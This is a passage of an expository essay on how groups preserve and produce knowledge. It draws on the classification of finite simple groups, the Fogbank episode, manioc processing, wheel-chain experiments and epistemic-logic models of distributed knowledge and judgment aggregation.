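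Each experiment measured the mass in two ways, from decays into two photons and from decays into four electrons or muons. ATLAS obtained 126.02 and 124.51 GeV, and CMS obtained 124.70 and 125.59, with uncertainties between 0.34 and 0.52. The photons gave the higher value in ATLAS and the lower in CMS, which looks more like chance than a real difference between the two kinds of decay. If the four results were independent, their weighted average would be 125.11 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.22. The joint analysis, which accounted for errors that affect several results at once, gave 125.09 with an uncertainty of 0.24.

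### Classifying the finite simple groups

The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups had no second detector and, for most of the project, no management. Simple groups are worth listing because every finite group breaks down into them, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes, although two different groups can have the same parts. The six rotations of a regular hexagon break down into a simple group with two operations and another with three, and the 24 rotations of a cube into simple groups with 2, 2, 2 and 3 operations. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, form a simple group, so they do not break down further. Ronan calls such groups "symmetry atoms" in *The Classification*.

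A group of the simplest of the theorem's three kinds consists of the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides. A group of the second kind consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. Groups of the third kind, called groups of Lie type, come from grids of numbers in finite number systems. The 26 exceptions are called sporadic groups, and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

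A theorem by Walter Feit and John Thompson in the early 1960s gave mathematicians a way to divide the proof. They showed that every finite simple group, apart from the polygon kind, contains an operation that cancels itself when performed twice, as a half-turn does. Mathematicians could then pick such an operation and study the part of the group that commutes with it, meaning the operations that give the same result whether they come before or after it. Remmert and Waldecker describe an earlier result by Richard Brauer and Kenneth Fowler, that only finitely many simple groups can share any given part of this kind. So a mathematician could take one possible part and ask which simple groups contain it. In 1965 Zvonimir Janko did this and discovered a new sporadic group with 175,560 operations.

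Mathematicians passed results to one another as published theorems. Someone who had settled one case could cite the Feit–Thompson theorem without having read its 255-page proof. Daniel Gorenstein's 1972 programme made this easier on a large scale, because a young mathematician could contribute by taking up a single case without mastering the field. People who were there have told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. Gorenstein then assigned tasks and tracked progress. Mathematicians also shared much in person, at conferences and during year-long programmes. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, stresses the importance of these meetings.

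Even the size of the proof is uncertain. Steingart puts it at 300 to 500 articles totaling 5,000 to 10,000 pages, fewer pages than Remmert and Waldecker report. Some of the disagreement may be about what belongs to the proof, since mathematicians proved many of the results for their own sake and only later found that the classification needed them.

Gorenstein wrote that the classification of finite simple groups "was completed" in February 1981. Elwes (2006), in *An enormous theorem*, recalls that many mathematicians were sceptical, and they had reason to be. The quasithin case, which deals with simple groups that are small in a certain technical sense, relied on a long, unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. The programme had listed the case correctly, but people treated it as settled when nobody could point to a complete proof, which was a failure of record-keeping more than of reasoning.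 *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions that Jean-Pierre Serre had argued for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem.

After Aschbacher and Smith's repair in 2004, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another case that the original proof had left out, according to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Neither repair added a new group to the list, which is encouraging about the theorem but does not show that the earlier confidence in the proof was justified. For more than twenty years, people who trusted the announcement relied on an incomplete proof.

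Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had meanwhile begun to rewrite the whole proof, for two reasons. The original contained duplications and false starts, and some contributors had worked on it before anybody knew what the final theorem would say. The people who understood it were also getting older, and few young mathematicians were entering a field whose main problem was thought to be solved. Gorenstein died before the first volume of this second-generation proof appeared in 1994. In 2015, Scientific American reported on a 350-page overview that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon had written of the original proof. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described the rewriting as part way through.

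The tenth volume came out in 2023, with Inna Capdeboscq as an additional author. The work was still unfinished in August 2026, when Nie and colleagues called it a continuing programme and a major undertaking. By then Aschbacher was over 80 and Solomon was in his late seventies. Until this better organised proof is finished, the only complete published proof of the classification is the earlier one, which is scattered and has been repaired.

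Nie and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, are also translating the proof into a form that a computer can check. They have reached the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which is an important part of the classification but far from all of it.

### The arithmetic of chained trust

The calculation for the ten-lemma proof gives a worse result for 100 contributions, about one for each author of the classification. If each contribution has a 0.99 chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 0.37, so even a very careful team would probably make at least one mistake. Checking that removes nine out of ten mistakes raises the chance that all are right to about 0.90.

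The second figure is based on the assumption that a checker is equally likely to catch a mistake in any contribution. Seifert and Hutchins give a reason to doubt this. When the workload on a ship's bridge is high, people may make more mistakes because of stress and have less attention left to catch each other's.

Suppose people produce 90 of the contributions in calm conditions and 10 in a hurry. Each calm contribution has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a mistake, and a checker misses 5 per cent of those mistakes. For the hurried contributions, the figures are 5.5 per cent and 55 per cent. Averaged over all 100 contributions, the error rate is still 1 per cent and the miss rate still 10 per cent. But the chance that everything is right after checking falls from 0.90 to about 0.72, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the ten hurried contributions. A team that knew which contributions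 were hurried would do much better to check them again than to spread the extra effort evenly.

When mistakes tend to occur together, the chance that every contribution is right can also be higher. Suppose all 100 contributions rest on one definition, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and there are no other mistakes. The chance that all are right is then 0.99, compared with 0.37 if each contribution had a separate, independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. But checking may then be almost useless, because readers who accept the same definition will find nothing wrong with any contribution, however many of them check.

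The ship's three bearings show how several checks can fail together. If the gyrocompass is off by five degrees, every bearing is off by five degrees in the same direction. Usually the three lines then form a large triangle, and the plotter notices. But if the ship and the three landmarks all lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single point, elsewhere on that circle, and the plotter sees no sign of the error. Measuring the depth could reveal the mistake because it does not involve the compass.

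The calculation for 100 contributions also assumes that every one is essential. The duplication that made the classification inefficient may have made it safer in places. If two people prove a lemma independently, and each proof has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000.

Nie and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 30,298 definitions and theorems behind the Bender–Suzuki theorem, many of them steps too small for an ordinary paper to mention. The items did not all depend on one another in a single line. The longest chain had 458 links, and half of the items had at most two links below them. A mistake could therefore have very different effects depending on where it was. One stretch of the map had just one item at each level, which suggests that much of the later argument depends on those few items. The most widely used definition directly supported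 6,016 other items. Independent checks are especially valuable in places like these.

### Keeping knowledge usable

A mathematical library may contain every page of a proof and still be hard to use. Nie and colleagues began with 357 pages from three books, supplied by a human collaborator. Tracing what these relied on added twelve more sources and another 680 pages, some in German or French. Two of the original books defined the same term differently. One required a condition to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind, while the other required it for at least one. The definitions are equivalent, but only because of another theorem. One definition also contained a misprint, which stopped the work until a person read the proof and saw what the condition should have been.

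An expert might hardly notice such a misprint, because an expert who knows the proof knows what the definition is for. So a store of knowledge has to include people who can repair it, and those people have to be replaced. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a working team must produce its results and reproduce itself at the same time. They describe a novice navigator on a ship that was directly west of its harbour at noon. Someone asked him how much farther west it could go and still be back by 16:00. He measured the distance the ship could cover in four hours and marked it off from the harbour, which would have left no time to return. A more experienced man pointed out the mistake. The right method is to subtract the time needed to get home from the four hours, then sail west for half of what is left. If home is an hour away, the ship can go on for an hour and a half.

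This correction was possible because the two men were working side by side. Experts pass on much of what they know in this way without ever writing it down, so their publications can become harder to use when a group of them dies or retires. Steingart's title refers to the "uninvention" of the classification. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had used the same word about nuclear weapons, arguing that designing them depends partly on skills that people learn from one another, and that a country could lose these skills if it stopped practising them.

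The United States did lose one such skill. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government later decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

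Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the process from the surviving records, but their Fogbank had the wrong properties. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained why in 2009. Better modern methods of cleaning one ingredient had removed a chemical that the process needed. The original workers had not known it was essential. They had specified an upper limit for the chemical but no lower one, so even with a perfect copy of the specification, the new engineers could have removed the chemical completely. Workers now add it on purpose.

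## Can a technique work for generations when nobody knows why it works?

A technique is causally opaque if it works but its users do not know why its steps are needed. The original Fogbank process was opaque in one respect, but engineers had designed the rest of it. Some traditional techniques seem to have had no designer. People in South America, for example, could make poisonous roots safe to eat long before any chemist had identified cyanide.

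### How a technique improves without a designer

Researchers attribute such techniques to cumulative cultural evolution, in which improvements build up over generations until people can do something none of them could have invented alone. First, someone has to do something differently, as an experiment or by mistake. Learners must prefer to copy people who do well, and copy them accurately enough to reproduce whatever made them successful. If the group retains the improvement for long enough, someone may add another.

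Suppose that one in 50 random changes to a recipe is useful, and that each person tries five changes in a lifetime. One person has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a useful change. A line of 20 people has about an 87 per cent chance, although none of them is cleverer. But if each learner has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the discovery out, it has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting through 20 handovers. If each learner's chance of leaving it out is 1 per cent, its chance of lasting rises to 82 per cent.

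Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that larger populations produce more new ideas and are less likely to lose rare skills by chance.

In a planned division of labour, like the one on a ship's bridge, somebody understands each piece, but cumulative cultural evolution doesn't require that. A family whose food makes people ill will have fewer imitators, even if nobody knows what the family is doing wrong. But learners often copy everything a successful person does, so they may pick up useless habits along with useful ones.

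Even pigeons can improve on what they learn from each other. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two homing pigeons repeatedly flew home together. Researchers then replaced one with an inexperienced bird, and later did the same with the more experienced member of each new pair. The routes became more and more direct, although the pigeons probably had no theory of navigation to pass on.

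### Bitter manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil. Its bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, which releases hydrogen cyanide when an enzyme in the plant breaks it down. The enzyme and the linamarin are in different parts of the root's tissue, so they mix only when something crushes the root, such as an animal's teeth or a grater.

In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich made manioc a standard example of causal opacity. He describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the starch and fibre from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking them.

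Chemists can now explain these steps. Grating brings the enzyme into contact with the linamarin, and washing carries away much of the poison. Waiting gives the enzyme more time to work. Boiling and baking drive off hydrogen cyanide, which evaporates easily. The order matters because heat destroys the enzyme. Someone who boils large pieces without grating them first may leave much of the linamarin in place, and bacteria in the gut can then release cyanide from it.

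A large dose of cyanide causes vomiting, dizziness and sometimes death within hours, so people would soon connect it with the meal. The harm from smaller doses is much harder to notice. The body uses sulphur from protein to convert cyanide into a less poisonous substance, thiocyanate. Thiocyanate interferes with the thyroid's use of iodine and can contribute to a goitre, a swelling of the neck that develops over months or years. People who eat a lot of badly processed manioc and little protein for several weeks can also develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs that begins suddenly after many meals that seemed harmless.

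Henrich asks what would happen if a woman tested which steps were necessary. She might find that boiling alone removed the bitter taste and nobody felt sick afterwards. She would save hours of work, and her family could seem healthy for years. If each person who ate such food had a 2 per cent chance of getting konzo in a given year, a family of six would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through the year without a case. Neighbours might start copying the family, because skipping steps would leave more time for other work.

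The Portuguese brought manioc from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century, but the Amazonian methods of preparing it did not reliably come with it. Many African communities developed effective methods of their own, such as soaking the roots for several days. In the Bandundu region of what was then Zaire, a new road made it easier to sell manioc in the capital, and families began to soak the roots for less time. Researchers including Thorkild Tylleskär and Hans Rosling linked this shortcut to outbreaks of konzo.

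People who process manioc generally know that bitter roots are poisonous, and the taste is a useful warning. But they may not know why they should wait two days after the bitterness has gone. There is no record of how the Tukanoan method began, so its origin in trial and error is an inference. The inference is plausible because an inventor would have had to discover a delayed effect without any way of measuring the poison.

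### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tracked how a technique improved and tested its users' understanding as it did so. They asked students in Lille, France, to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

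The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster. Each weight contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the axle, so a weight at the outermost position, about 37 centimetres out, contributes about 33 times as much as the same weight at the innermost, 6.5 centimetres out. The wheel is therefore easier to speed up when the weights are close in. But if the wheel starts with more weight towards the top and on the downhill side, that weight helps to turn it as it falls. Shifting the centre of mass this way requires moving some weights outwards, which increases the moment of inertia, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

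The researchers organised 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and, except for the first in each chain, could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. They earned more if they did well and if the next student did well. Afterwards they were tested on ten pairs of wheels, and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster or whether there was no difference. Five pairs tested their understanding of the effect of inertia, and five tested their understanding of the effect of the centre of mass.

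The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, closing roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum of about 154. The average test score barely changed, going from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the psychologist Rachel Kendal remarked that even physics or engineering students did not find the wheel intuitive.

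However, the students had some understanding of the wheel. They scored better than chance on the test, and they tended to put the centre of mass either at the axle or in the upper, downhill part of the wheel, where it could help. So the experiment shows that a technique can improve while understanding stays the same, but not that it can improve with no understanding at all.

Another 70 students could also write down a theory for the next person in the chain. Speeds improved at about the same rate as without the theories. Understanding hardly changed either, apart from a slight advantage for students at the end of the chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass and 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

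Students who inherited a correct but incomplete theory tried a narrower range of wheels. Those who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. Each group probably did worse on the factor its theory left out because it never saw what happened when that factor varied. Students who inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels also understood the centre of mass less well.

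With two factors, the gain on one roughly made up for the loss on the other, but a theory about one of ten factors might distract people from the other nine. For example, a manioc processor who believed that the only purpose of processing was to remove the bitter taste would stop too soon.

### Did the experiment miss what people understood?

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, think that technical reasoning plays a much larger part in this. They mean the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to a new situation, without necessarily putting it into words. Their paper *The elephant in the room* criticizes most accounts of improving technology for concentrating on social abilities, such as teaching and imitation, and neglecting technical reasoning.

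Osiurak's team objected to the Lille test because "no difference" was always a wrong answer. One of them explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students might have assumed the three options were right about equally often, and so chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. The team built a similar wheel, wrote two new tests without the misleading option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

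The objection is reasonable, but a misleading option would lower scores at every position in the chain. Such an option could hide a small improvement in understanding more easily than a large one.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) reports a further experiment in which only partial or degraded information was passed on. The wheels still improved, the solutions became more alike and understanding increased, whereas mistakes should have accumulated if people were merely copying. People were apparently reconstructing what was missing. This helps to explain how a technique can survive careless teaching, at least when learners can test their guesses within seconds, though a manioc processor may have to wait years to find out whether a guess was right.

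Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Wheel speeds rose again. Scores on the Lille-style test rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The quality of the written theories, however, rated from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

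Predicting what an unfamiliar wheel will do is still a good test of understanding. The written theories also have a weakness as evidence, because each person had read the previous person's theory. Some of the improvement may have come from copying a good sentence and adding to it, in much the same way as the wheels improved.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex avoided the problem of measuring understanding by running online chains in which some people had nothing to understand. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the same rules as the wheel, but was never told about a wheel. For a third group, the researchers assigned rewards to the slider positions at random, so knowing the reward for one arrangement did not help predict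 the reward for any other.

Rewards rose over the generations in all three groups, including the third, where people could improve only by finding something better by chance and passing it on. But the second group earned about 11 pence more per attempt than the third, out of a maximum of 40. Part of this was a lucky head start, because people like symmetrical arrangements and symmetrical wheels always roll.

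In a second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels. The difference fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. Reasoning helped people find a promising region, but it helped less with fine adjustments, when most changes made things worse. People who could see the wheel did not earn reliably more than those with unlabelled sliders in either experiment. That counts against the idea that a special ability to reason about physical objects drives the improvement.

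The results from these 900 participants are the clearest evidence that cultural transmission can produce some improvement without causal understanding, though they also show that understanding speeds up the improvement. But all the participants were adjusting four settings on someone else's design, and Saral and colleagues acknowledge that inventing something new may require more reasoning.

### What traditional bow makers know

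Students who spend 20 minutes with an unfamiliar wheel may not be representative of people who have used a tool all their lives. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) introduces a project on the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on bows for hunting. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers and compared the makers' beliefs about the trade-offs in a bow with findings from experiments and engineering research.

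A bow involves many such trade-offs. If a maker leaves a limb 10 per cent thicker, it becomes about 33 per cent stiffer, because stiffness increases with the cube of the thickness. It stores more energy for the same bend. But the archer has to pull harder, the wood at the surface stretches 10 per cent further and may break, and the limb is heavier to move.

The bow makers understood some of these relationships but not others. Skilled makers therefore do more than copy, though their understanding does not account for the whole bow. Boyd, quoted in Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, concluded that complex technologies can evolve with only partial causal understanding. Harris added that the makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of certain key aspects of their equipment.

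It also suggests caution about ancient tools. The Past's *Technological evolution* reports on a January 2026 paper about early arrow poison in southern Africa. Anders Högberg, who also led the Gothenburg experiment, said using such poison requires an understanding of cause and effect. Hunters probably knew that the poison weakened their prey, and planned accordingly. That doesn't show whether they knew why each step in preparing it was necessary.

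### Knowledge with no expert behind it

The first premise of the repository argument is that an expert understands each piece. For most of the history of manioc processing, nobody understood the waiting step, yet people preserved it, passed it on and relied on it. So a group can use a technique even when none of its members understands one of the pieces. This strengthens the argument as a claim about what groups can do, but such cases are not evidence that humans can understand everything groups can do. Nor are they evidence of cognitive closure, since biochemists eventually worked out what the steps were for.

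They also raise a problem for Hardwig's view that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. A Tukanoan girl learns from her mother, who learned from hers, and the chain may never reach anyone who compared families that waited with families that didn't. The evidence was in the health of these families, but nobody collected it. The girl can still have a good reason to trust the method if harmful methods tend to die out.

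Harmful customs don't always die out. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the Fore people of Papua New Guinea ate their dead relatives as an act of mourning. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed more than 2,000 people. Symptoms often appeared more than ten years after infection, and many Fore blamed sorcery. The delay hid the harm of the custom, as delay hides the benefit of a step in manioc processing, and the Fore taught the custom to their children just as faithfully. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years because many recovered anyway and people credited the treatment.

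Even when selection works, it can be extremely slow. Trying every arrangement of the Lille wheel would take more than 4,000 people making five attempts each. If the wheel had ten adjustable weights instead of four, it would have about 62 billion arrangements. People avoid most of this search by making small changes to something that already works, but then they may never reach a better design if several changes on the way to it make things worse.

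Copying can make this worse. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that when everyone is in close contact, an early solution can spread and improve so quickly that alternatives never catch up. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American production in 1900 but largely vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. Batteries were poor at the time, though, so more patience might not have produced a good electric car much sooner.

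An opaque technique is also vulnerable when conditions change. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, had 1,093 people play an online fishing game and leave written advice for the next generation. Better players' advice was more likely to be passed on, although players didn't know this and couldn't tell how well they were doing. In half of the groups, each bait kept catching the same kind of fish. By the sixth generation, 95.5 per cent of messages in these groups mentioned bait and only 23.6 per cent mentioned fish. Players mostly passed on what to do, and their choices improved.

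In the other groups, the baits switched which fish they caught between generations, and 78.7 per cent of the final messages mentioned fish. People were now passing on which fish to aim for, and often which bait caught it. But the bait information was out of date by the time anyone read it, and these groups showed no clear improvement. Written explanations were not enough, because the players didn't know that the baits could change. Someone who knows what the two days in manioc processing are for can ask whether a colder place or a different variety needs three.

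## Can a group know something that none of its members could work out?

The Tukanoans could not have learned why manioc pulp has to stand for two days by talking among themselves, because none of them knew any part of the explanation. In other groups, the members together know enough to reach a conclusion, but each knows only part of what is needed. Logicians, economists and philosophers have built formal models of such groups, which help distinguish cases where the members only need to talk from cases where the group does something that no member could do alone.

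### Pooling what people know

Suppose a baker knows that her flour came from the north mill. An inspector knows that if the flour came from there, it is unsafe, but he doesn't know where it came from. In symbols, the baker knows p, the inspector knows that p implies q, and neither knows q.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, describes this situation using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every world they cannot rule out. Only two facts matter here, so four worlds are enough.

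| World | From the north mill? | Unsafe? | Can the baker rule it out? | Can the inspector rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |

World 1, where the flour is unsafe, is the real one. The baker cannot rule out world 2 and the inspector cannot rule out world 4, and the flour is safe in both, so neither knows that it is unsafe. But world 1 is the only world that neither can rule out. The two therefore have distributed knowledge that the flour is unsafe, meaning that this would follow if they pooled everything they know. Formally, let Pᵢ(w) be the set of worlds that person i cannot rule out when w is the real world. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim at w if the claim is true in every world in the intersection of its members' Pᵢ(w).

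Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, describe distributed knowledge as what someone would know if they could tell two worlds apart whenever any member of the group could. They also point out that the members would not always know this after talking. For example, the claim "the flour is unsafe and the baker doesn't know it" is true in world 1, so the baker and the inspector have distributed knowledge of it. It becomes false as soon as the inspector tells the baker that the flour is unsafe, so the baker can never know it.

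The baker and the inspector lack information, not reasoning ability. Either could draw the conclusion once the other had shared what they knew, so this example does not yet show a group knowing something that none of its members could work out.

### When members draw different inferences

Crescenzi (2024) studied groups whose members differ in how well they reason about their own knowledge in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*. A fully introspective person knows what they know and what they don't know. A positively introspective person knows what they know but may not notice what they don't know. A non-introspective person may do neither.

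Suppose an alarm sounds if and only if there is a fire. Bob can hear it, so he knows when there is a fire, but when he hears nothing, it doesn't occur to him that there is no fire. Carol is fully introspective but too far away to hear the alarm. If there is no fire, neither of them can rule one out, so the intersection of their sets of possibilities still contains both fire and no fire. By the standard definition, they have no distributed knowledge that there is no fire. But if Bob tells Carol what he would know in each case, she can reason that he would know if there were a fire, and since he doesn't, there isn't one. She can then tell him. The two can therefore learn more from each other than the standard definition counts as distributed knowledge.

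Carol can do all the reasoning in this case, but nobody can in a longer example of Crescenzi's, which has three people and four possible states of the world. Suppose the people are Ines, Jon and Kim, and exactly one of four valves is faulty, a different one in each state. The table shows which valves each person would still suspect, depending on which one is really faulty.

| Faulty valve | Ines suspects | Jon suspects | Kim suspects | All three suspect |
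|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

They now show each other their whole columns. Ines is non-introspective and only combines the columns, so she cannot tell valve 3 from valve 4.

Jon is positively introspective, and he thinks about the separate columns before he combines them. He notices that Ines narrows the fault down to valves 3 and 4 only when valve 3 is faulty, because if it were valve 4, she would still suspect valve 1. So when valve 3 is faulty, Jon can work out which valve it is. When valve 4 is faulty he can't, because he would have to infer it from what someone doesn't know.

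Kim is fully introspective and does draw such conclusions, but she combines the columns before she thinks about them. The combined column has "3, 4" in both of the last two rows, so the clue in Ines's column is lost and Kim cannot tell the two valves apart either.

So if the fault is in valve 4, everybody has heard everything the others knew at the start, and still nobody knows which valve is faulty. When they talk again, Jon reports that he would recognise a fault in valve 3 but not one in valve 4. Since Jon has not recognised a fault in valve 3, Kim concludes that the fault is in valve 4. After one more round, the others know too.

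### Crescenzi's theorem

Jon and Kim get different results partly because they make their inferences in different orders. Crescenzi finds seven ways of revising knowledge, which he calls revision types. Non-introspective people have one type, and each of the other two kinds of people has three: they may reflect on everyone's reports before combining them, combine them before reflecting, or work through each person's report separately and then combine the results. One type ranks at least as high as another if it always yields at least as much knowledge from the same reports. Neither Jon's type nor Kim's ranks above the other.

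The theorem concerns a finite group and a finite number of possible states. It assumes that:

- whatever the members know at the start is true
- they honestly tell each other everything they know, for as many rounds as necessary
- nobody's revision type changes
- everyone draws all the logical consequences of the facts they have combined.

Let K₁, …, K_N be what the members know at the start and θ₁, …, θ_N their revision types. Then their distributed knowledge is

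K_D = (K₁, …, K_N)^θ̄, where θ̄ = θ₁ ∨ … ∨ θ_N.

Here θ̄ is the lowest type that ranks at least as high as every member's. The group ends up knowing what a single person of type θ̄ would have worked out from the original reports. If some member is of type θ̄, everyone can report to that member, and one round is enough. If no member is, the group contains exactly two top-ranking types, neither above the other. Two members, one of each type, can then reach the same knowledge together in two rounds, as Jon and Kim did.

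Crescenzi calls this a wisdom-of-crowds effect. It refutes the common view that distributed knowledge is always what one well-informed listener would know. But it gives the repository argument only modest support. When the conversation ends, every member knows which valve is faulty, so the group knows nothing that its members don't. And Kim could have identified the valve alone after the first round if she had thought about the columns before combining them. The same is true of every such pair, since one of the two is always fully introspective and would have succeeded by reasoning in a better order.

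Ines could have identified the valve without the others. Her column is different in every row, so she only had to ask herself which fault would leave her suspecting exactly those valves. The group made up for her failure to reflect on what she already knew. If all three had fully thought through their own knowledge beforehand, the order of inference would not have mattered and the standard definition would have given the right answer.

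The number two also follows from there being only seven types, so it is not evidence that two experts are enough for a difficult proof. Everyone in the model hears everything, so the theorem does not establish what people could achieve if each saw only a small part of a problem.

### Knowing how to do something together

One person can't get a heavy couch round a corner and through a narrow doorway, but two people can, with one at each end. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, give this as an example of an ability that belongs to a group. They also describe two researchers, one who can prove a lemma and another who can prove a theorem from it, which is a two-person version of the ten-lemma proof.

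On their definition, a group knows how to reach a goal if it has a strategy and distributed knowledge that the strategy will end and succeed. The strategy may have many steps. These can include anything a member or smaller team can do, independent actions that several members or teams perform at once, and actions that only the whole group can perform, like moving the couch.

Another of their examples involves two doctors, whom we can imagine as a heart specialist and a kidney specialist with a patient who has both heart and kidney disease. The heart specialist is sure about the heart disease but doesn't know whether the kidneys are affected. The right treatment for the heart depends on that, so there is no treatment she knows will work. The kidney specialist has the same problem, because he is sure about the kidney disease but doesn't know whether the heart is affected. When they pool what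 they know, they learn that the patient has both diseases. Each can then choose the right treatment for the disease they specialise in, and together they can cure the patient if the treatments don't interfere with each other.

A group's know-how can also be less than the sum of its members'. If one person knows p and another knows q, the two have distributed knowledge of both, but abilities don't always combine this way. One person may know how to open a door and another how to shut it, yet together they can't make it open and shut at once. Even when two goals are compatible, the plans for reaching them may take different numbers of steps, and the goals may never both be met at the same time.

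Liu and Wang prove that a short list of axioms and rules captures all valid reasoning about such abilities. According to one axiom, if a group knows how to get into a position where it would know how to reach a goal, it already knows how to reach that goal. This lets a chain of lemmas count as a single ability. But the group must have distributed knowledge in advance that its strategy will work, and people starting on an open problem rarely have that. Many mathematicians thought Gorenstein's programme was unrealistic, for example, although it eventually led to a proof.

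The logic also does not explain how groups come to do more than their members. It assumes that two people can move the couch. Liu and Wang suggest in passing that brainstorming might let a group rule out worlds that no member can rule out, so the group would know more than its members do when they pool their knowledge. They leave this for future work, and anyone who adds it to the model will still have to explain how people rule out those worlds.

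### A conclusion that every member rejects

A group can hold a view that no member holds if it votes on its reasons. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, begin with three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks both conditions hold. Another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant's behaviour would have broken one. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority also thinks the defendant is not liable. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma, and it arises even though each judge is consistent.

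When a decision depends on three conditions, every member can disagree with the group's conclusion. Suppose a hospital committee must adopt a drug if it is effective, safe and affordable, and reject it otherwise.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Affordable? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pharmacist | yes | no | yes | no |
| Accountant | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

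If the committee votes on the three conditions and derives its decision from the results, it adopts a drug that every member thinks it should reject.

Replacing majority voting with some other method would not remove the underlying problem. List and Pettit restate a theorem from their earlier work, which applies whenever a group has to judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction. No procedure can meet all of these requirements:

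- it works for any consistent opinions that the members might have
- it gives every member equal weight
- it decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that proposition
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views, including whatever follows from them.

The hospital committee violates the third requirement, because it ignores what its members think about adopting the drug.

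*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* attributes to Pettit the claim that some groups face overwhelming pressure to keep their views rational as a set, even if many or all of their members reject some of those views. For example, a committee that has publicly declared a drug effective, safe and affordable cannot easily refuse it under its own rules.

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that we cannot generally predict a group's judgement on a question from its members' opinions on that question alone. We also need their opinions on related questions. If all three members of the hospital committee had doubted only the drug's safety, each would still have opposed adopting it, but the committee would have rejected it.

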